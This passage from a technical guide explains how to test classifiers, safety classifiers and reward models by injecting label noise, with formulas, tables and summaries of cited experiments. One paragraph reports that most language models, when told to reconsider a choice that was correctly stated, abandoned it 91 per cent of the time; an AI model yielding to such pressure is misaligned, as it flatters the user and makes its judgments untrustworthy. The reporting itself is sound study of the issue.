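A class can also fail early because it has too few examples, as the neighbour-vote calculation showed. The tester can check for this by cutting every class to the same size. If frogs and horses then collapse at about the same noise rate as deer, the deer features may be no worse than theirs.

That comparison makes all classes equally common, so it doesn't test the effect of rarity. Suppose there are 500 deer and 5,000 examples of each of the other nine classes. At 20 per cent uniform noise, 400 deer keep their label, but 1,000 images from other classes also become "deer". More than 70 per cent of the "deer" labels are then wrong, although only 20 per cent of actual deer are mislabelled. A model with well-separated features can still recognise deer because the wrong "deer" labels are spread thinly across the other nine classes, but a model with overlapping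 features may not be able to.

To test whether rarity causes the collapse, she cuts the frog class to 500 examples, leaves the other classes at full size and repeats the sweep. She then does the same with another class, in case frogs are unusual. If several clean classes collapse only when they are rare, she should collect more deer examples or balance the data before investigating the features.

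Variety within a class has a similar effect because it divides the class into small groups. If 5,000 deer are spread evenly over ten types, each type has only 500 examples, whereas 5,000 nearly identical frogs are all examples of one type. To control for this, the tester can cluster each class using features from an independent model, then select examples from the other classes to match the number and size of the deer clusters. If a class has too few clusters, she can compare a single type of deer with an equally large cluster of frogs.

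Each comparison needs several subsamples, because a single draw may leave out an important group. The memorised fraction should also be similar across runs, since a smaller dataset can change how quickly a network memorises its labels.

### Crossing corrected labels with a changed representation

To separate the remaining explanations, the tester repeats the sweep with corrected labels, with a new representation, and with both. She keeps the same injected changes wherever possible and the same classifier on top of the features. If the original model learned its features from the bad labels, she should retrain them on the corrected labels, because the old features may still mix the two classes.

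The table gives the calculated position of the jump for a well-fitted model when she relabels deer as "horse". The calculation assumes that corrections remove all mistakes but leave ambiguity unchanged, and that the new representation removes all avoidable overlap.

| Cause | Original | Corrected labels | New representation | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the deer mislabelled "horse" | 37.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 50% |
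| A group of deer mixed with a fifth horses in the features | 37.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Both problems | 22% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Photographs that are 80% likely to show a deer and 20% a horse | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Images that contain several objects can cause both questionable labels and reliance on shortcuts. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that 63.8 per cent of the shortcut cues it identified in ImageNet were also defining features of another class. If many photographs labelled "deer" also contain horses, the label is questionable and the horse can become a shortcut for "deer". In classes where accuracy was more than 20 points lower on images with a strong cue, 42 per cent of those images contained several objects.

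A new representation can also hide a labelling problem. If most moose in the deer class are labelled "horse", a model that recognises moose will learn the error. Another model may not separate moose from other deer, in which case the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones and the jump moves. The tester should therefore correct the labels even if changing the representation seems to solve the problem.

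A collapse caused by ambiguity remains after both changes because the information is missing from the input. Under uniform noise, two separate problems could also each be enough to cause a collapse, so neither change alone would remove it. If the collapse disappears only when both changes are made together, both problems were probably present. If it remains, the possible causes include ambiguity, class size and any cue shared by the two representations.

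| | New representation doesn't move or remove the jump | New representation moves or removes the jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrected labels don't move or remove the jump** | Supports ambiguity, a small or varied class, or a shared shortcut; if making both changes removes the jump, supports both bad labels and fragile features | Supports fragile features in the original representation |
| **Corrected labels move or remove the jump** | Supports bad labels | Supports both causes acting together, or label errors in a group that only the original representation recognises |

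## Running the test on language-model classifiers and reward models

Developers also train language models to classify text, for instance to screen a chatbot's messages for harmful content. Most of these safety classifiers label text as either "harmful" or "unharmful", whatever the kind of harm. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers. Developers train it on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt, then use its scores to improve the chatbot. Neither kind of model sorts its inputs into ten classes, so the tester has to divide the data another way before looking for a collapse in one part of it.

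### What takes the place of a class

For a safety classifier, the natural groups are categories of harm, such as hate speech or self-harm. The dataset supplies the category, so the model doesn't have to predict it. A gap within one category is therefore a calibration error, unlike the gap within a true class.

Classifier performance can differ widely between categories before anyone injects noise. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested safety classifiers on Instagram's content rules and found an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A steep decline under noise in the second category would be hard to interpret without a control of similar difficulty.

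Preference data have no built-in classes, because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. The tester can instead group the pairs by prompt topic. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures the calibration of reward models on a benchmark with categories such as factuality, maths and safety. The tester can also group pairs by the kind of disagreement, such as factual errors or tone.

The arbitrary order of the answers also affects the measurement. *RewardUQ* (2026) computes calibration error on a test set that contains every pair in both orders. The first answer therefore wins exactly half the time, and its average predicted probability is also one half, so the signed gap between the two is always zero. The tester should instead calculate the signed gap from the model's confidence in the answer it prefers, which is the same in both orders.

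### Flipping preference labels

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The score difference therefore equals the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)).

Suppose annotators prefer A with probability P, and the tester flips each label with probability e. The recorded label favours A if they preferred A and the label survived, or if they preferred B and the label flipped:

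(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e

If a fraction e of preference labels is flipped at random, the probability that a label favours a given response can't exceed 1 − e, so in a well-fitted reward model the score difference between two responses can't exceed log((1 − e)/e). This cap is about 2.2 at 10 per cent noise, 1.1 at 25 per cent and zero at 50 per cent. The table gives the calculated log-odds for three pairs.

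| Annotators who prefer A | No flips | 10% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Below 50 per cent noise the model still prefers the right answer in every pair, but its scores barely distinguish strong preferences from mild ones. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels should cap score differences at about 2.2. If many exceed that, training has gone beyond fitting the noisy posterior.

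Since the formula is linear in P, it also holds for a category's average. In a category where 30 per cent of labels already go against the majority view, randomly flipping 10 per cent of labels raises that share to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34 per cent. In a category with no disagreement, the share rises from 0 to 10 per cent. A well-fitted model's signed gap therefore falls by 4 points in the first category and 10 in the second. As with ambiguous classes, the most contested category has the flattest curve, so a tester who looks for bad labels where the curve is steepest would choose the wrong category.

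The formula holds only when flips are random and equally likely in both directions. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) uses the same factor, 1 − 2e, to argue that random label swaps can only shrink a difference measured on a safety benchmark. It also warns that errors related to the model's score could enlarge the difference.

Disagreement over labels is often high before any noise is injected. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of about 169,000 answer pairs, the dataset's researchers and annotators agreed on roughly 63 per cent of choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, infers existing noise of 10 to 15 per cent. That looks too low, because if both groups go against the majority view independently at the same rate d, they agree on d² + (1 − d)² of pairs, and 63 per cent agreement implies a d of about 24 per cent. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped 25 per cent of the HH-RLHF labels because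 they contradicted a model's preferences, and training on the flipped labels gave better results than the originals did.

To inject directed noise, the tester needs a feature that distinguishes the two answers, such as length. She might flip labels only where the longer answer won. If annotators prefer the longer answer in 70 per cent of some recognisable group of pairs, a well-fitted model starts to prefer the shorter answer once she has flipped about 29 per cent of those wins (1 − 0.5/0.7).

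Researchers have also used the flip formula to correct training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2024 method, Robust DPO, that subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels from the loss and divides the result by 1 − 2e. At 50 per cent noise the divisor is zero and the labels contain no information. The tester knows e, so she can run a similar correction as a control. If a category's confidence stays low after the correction, the cap does not fully explain it.

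### Noise experiments on reward models

Wu's experiment is close to an injection sweep. He trained two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million weights) and Gemma-2 (2 billion weights), on HH-RLHF for one epoch each, with 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the labels swapped. He used five seeds per setting for DeBERTa and three for Gemma-2.

DeBERTa's accuracy on unchanged test pairs fell by 0.9 points at 10 per cent noise and 4.5 points at 30 per cent, then dropped to chance at 50 per cent. The average score difference between the chosen and rejected answers shrank much sooner. Wu estimates that it halved at 16 per cent noise for DeBERTa and 33 per cent for Gemma.

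In a well-fitted model, each score difference shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − 2e, where e is the noise rate, so the average should halve by 25 per cent noise. Gemma's average halved later, which suggests that one epoch was too short for the clean model to reach its full score differences. Wu's fitted S-shaped curve may also misplace the halfway point, since he ran no tests between 30 and 50 per cent noise.

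He does not report calibration error, but the share of test pairs that DeBERTa got right with high confidence fell from 39 per cent to almost none at 50 per cent noise, while confident mistakes did not increase. This is consistent with the model approaching the noisy posterior and memorising little. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30 per cent noise. Qiao and Low's theory predicts this kind of shift, because noise reduces the advantage of true features over a shortcut.

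The damage depended on which pairs Wu swapped. Swapping the 30 per cent with the smallest score differences reversed DeBERTa's preference on 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 23 per cent for swapping the 30 per cent with the largest. Oyen and colleagues found the opposite on artificial data, where errors on the clearest examples did the most harm. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. But a wrong label on a clear pair should change the weights more, so the result still lacks a convincing explanation.

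Annotators probably make most of their errors on close pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulated this by making flips more likely when the difference between two items was smaller. With its formula at a temperature of 1, a difference of 2 gives a 12 per cent chance of a flip and a difference of 0.2 gives 45 per cent. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also made the flip rate depend on the pair, and accuracy fell sharply for every existing training method it compared, including methods designed for noisy preferences.

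Only one of these experiments gives results by category. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences with seven levels, from much worse to much better. They replaced 25 to 100 per cent of the labels with a level drawn at random. Three of the seven levels reverse a clear preference and one is a tie, so replacing 25 per cent of labels reverses only about 11 per cent of clear preferences and turns another 4 per cent into ties. The table gives accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark.

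| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (calculated) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 94.1 | 72.8 | 89.7 | 80.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 93.0 | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| 50% | 21% | 89.4 | 63.6 | 87.8 | 61.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 87.2 | 54.8 | 74.3 | 72.4 |
| 100% | 43% | 54.2 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 66.8 |

The apparent collapse in safety depends on the test questions. On the first benchmark, safety accuracy falls by 2 points up to 50 per cent replacement and then by more than 13 in the next step. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the same models' safety accuracy falls only from 82.6 to 81.5 per cent over that step. Reasoning accuracy on the first benchmark falls by 18 points and then recovers 10 with even more noise, which suggests that chance alone can move a category by that much. The tables don't report variation between seeds.

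Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels one level up or down. Average accuracy was 84.6 per cent with every label moved and 84.3 with none moved. A one-level move can create or break a tie but never reverses a preference, so this result is little evidence of resistance to flips.

### Safety classifiers and fine-tuned language models

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a small safety classifier, LeanGuard, on about 127,000 conversations with up to 30 per cent of the labels flipped. Its average F1 fell steadily from 83.0 with clean labels to 82.2, 81.5 and 80.6 at 10, 20 and 30 per cent noise. The F1 of a second model, T5, fell from 80.0 to 75.4. Na recommends a "calibrated" classifier of this kind but doesn't report calibration error or results by harm category under noise. A classifier can have a nearly flat F1 curve and still be severely underconfident, because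 at 30 per cent noise a model that fits the noisy labels well would assign a probability of only 0.7 to even its clearest verdicts.

A model's calibration before noise is injected also matters, because a little noise can bring an overconfident model closer to calibration. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares 13 safety classifiers on seven benchmarks without injecting noise, and their average ECE ranges from 8.8 to 25.8 points.

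Existing errors in safety data may also be mostly in one direction. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), annotators who apply cautious rules tend to label borderline cases "harmful". Flipping more labels from "unharmful" to "harmful" adds to that error, while flipping them the other way partly cancels it. Comparing the two sweeps can show which direction the existing errors favor.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped labels while fine-tuning three language models. The table gives their accuracy in judging whether a review is positive or negative.

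| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

The two smaller models fell steeply between 30 and 40 per cent label noise, before the 50 per cent threshold for two classes. Qwen2's final score is close to the 60 per cent expected from a model that has memorised every label. Its mean confidence would show whether that happened. Llama-2 did better with 30 per cent of its labels flipped than with none. On a question-answering task, it scored 79.0, 52.2 and 73.9 at the three noise rates. With one run at each rate, that curve would look like a collapse followed by a recovery.

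Pretraining and short training usually limit memorisation. Wu and Na each made a single pass through the data, so each wrong label affected the weights only once. Afsharrad and colleagues trained their Llama reward model for five epochs and found that it fitted its training labels less well as they added noise, which they take as evidence against memorisation. But in one of their runs with clean labels, the model matched the exact level of about 85 per cent of training labels and only 55 per cent of validation labels, so some memorisation is still possible in five epochs. The tester should measure the memorised fraction rather than assume it is zero.

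### Labels written by another model

Many teams now use a language model to label their training data. Its errors are harder to detect than human ones, because it may repeat the same mistake on every similar input. Khan and Misri had one language model write each example for an intended label, then label the example again without seeing the intended label. They kept the example only if the two labels matched. This removes examples that the model labels inconsistently but keeps any mistake that it makes both times.

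As a check, they had a model from another family label the test items, and it disagreed with 3.5 per cent of the labels. Their classifier misclassified 40 per cent of the disputed items and 12 per cent of the rest. In 16 of 33 disagreements about named options, the second model chose the wrong option that the directed noise would have used, compared with about 9 expected by chance. When they chose the partners without using the disputed items, the count was only 11. The errors of model labellers may therefore resemble directed noise more than uniform noise, but 33 items are too few to be sure.

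Shared errors are especially damaging when the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. Suppose the labelling model marks all questions about medication doses "harmful", and these questions make up 10 per cent of the self-harm category. A classifier that learns the mistake scores perfectly on them, and the category looks accurate and well calibrated at every noise rate. The tester needs a test sample labelled by people or by an unrelated model.

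In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a reward model disagreed with 22.9 per cent of the labels in a preference dataset that had no injected flips. The disputed pairs are a reasonable shortlist for human review, but the figure is not an error rate, because a disagreement doesn't show which label is wrong and even unrelated models can make the same mistakes.

Another experiment by Wu shows why reviewers should not see the recorded label. He asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps, and many justified the answer they had rejected. Language models were better at detecting when he calmly misstated their choice, but when he stated it correctly and told 13 models to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91 per cent of the time.

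### Which confidence to measure

A classifier with a fixed set of outputs gives each class a probability directly. A language model that writes its verdict assigns a probability to the word "harmful", and it may also write a confidence, such as "90 per cent sure". The written confidence can differ from the word's probability, and the flip formula applies only to probabilities that training fits to the flipped labels. If the training examples contain verdicts but no written percentages, the formula does not predict how the written confidence will change.

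Some safety classifiers write out their reasoning before the verdict. Na found that the verdict probabilities of one such model clustered near 0 and 1. When both models' thresholds were set to flag 1 per cent of harmless inputs, this model caught 10 per cent of harmful ones and LeanGuard caught 45 per cent. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes its verdict, so the probability reflects little of the original uncertainty.

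The tester can recover some of that uncertainty by sampling the reasoning several times and averaging the probabilities. If seven of ten samples give "harmful" a probability of 0.99 and three give it 0.01, the average is about 0.70. Averaging may change little in practice, since resampling altered the model's majority verdict on only 5 per cent of Na's inputs. The tester should choose one kind of confidence before the sweep and use it at every noise rate.

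### A reduced design for a costly model

A full sweep of a large model may take too much compute, so the tester can begin with a linear classifier on frozen features, with its penalty set on clean examples as before. For a reward model, this is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Each fit takes so little compute that the tester can repeat it dozens of times.

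The alternative is to train a small adapter, a set of added weights, while the original model stays fixed. This lets the features change a little but doesn't reliably prevent damage from noise. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, with 40 per cent of labels flipped, GPT-2 scored 73.9 per cent with an adapter and 75.5 per cent with full training. That study also cites 2024 work in which adapters withstood noise better.

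Noise rates of 0, 10 and 25 per cent are enough for a first look. With three runs at each rate, an adapter needs nine runs. Each run should use the full training set, because cutting it changes the curve. When Khan and Misri halved their training set, the accuracy lost to 20 per cent uniform noise rose from 3.4 to 5.6 points. If the system abstains below some threshold, the labels used to set that threshold should stay clean. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10 per cent of such labels cut the share of questions answered from 85 to under 9 per cent.

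She then picks two suspect categories and a control for each, matched on size, clean accuracy and existing disagreement. Disagreement matters most because it determines how far the curve should fall. For a category with a mean confidence of 0.80 on clean labels, the formula predicts 0.74 at 10 per cent noise and 0.65 at 25 per cent. She looks for a suspect category that departs from the formula's predictions while its control does not.

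Testing four categories across two steps between noise rates requires eight comparisons. At 80 per cent accuracy, and after correcting for eight comparisons, a test with 1,000 items per category has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a departure from smooth decline of about 6 percentage points. With 200 items per category, the departure must be about 14 points to have the same chance of detection. Variation between runs increases the departure needed in both cases.

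| Result | Conclusion it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A suspect departs from its expected curve and its control doesn't | Something particular to that category, other than its size or amount of disagreement | Whether the labels or the features are at fault, and where between two rates the change occurs |
| A suspect and its control both depart | A cause they share, such as small size | Whether the suspect also has a problem of its own |
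| All four follow their expected curves | No large collapse up to 25 per cent noise with this training method | Smaller jumps, higher rates, directed noise and full fine-tuning |

She can't distinguish a jump from a steep slope with only two steps, so even the first result doesn't meet the definition of a collapse. She also can't use frozen features to see how noisy labels affect feature learning. If a category departs, or the stakes are high enough, she can fully fine-tune the model on clean labels and at the one noise rate that matters most, with at least three seeds each. A departure that appears only after full fine-tuning suggests changed features or memorised labels, and the memorised fraction helps her tell which.
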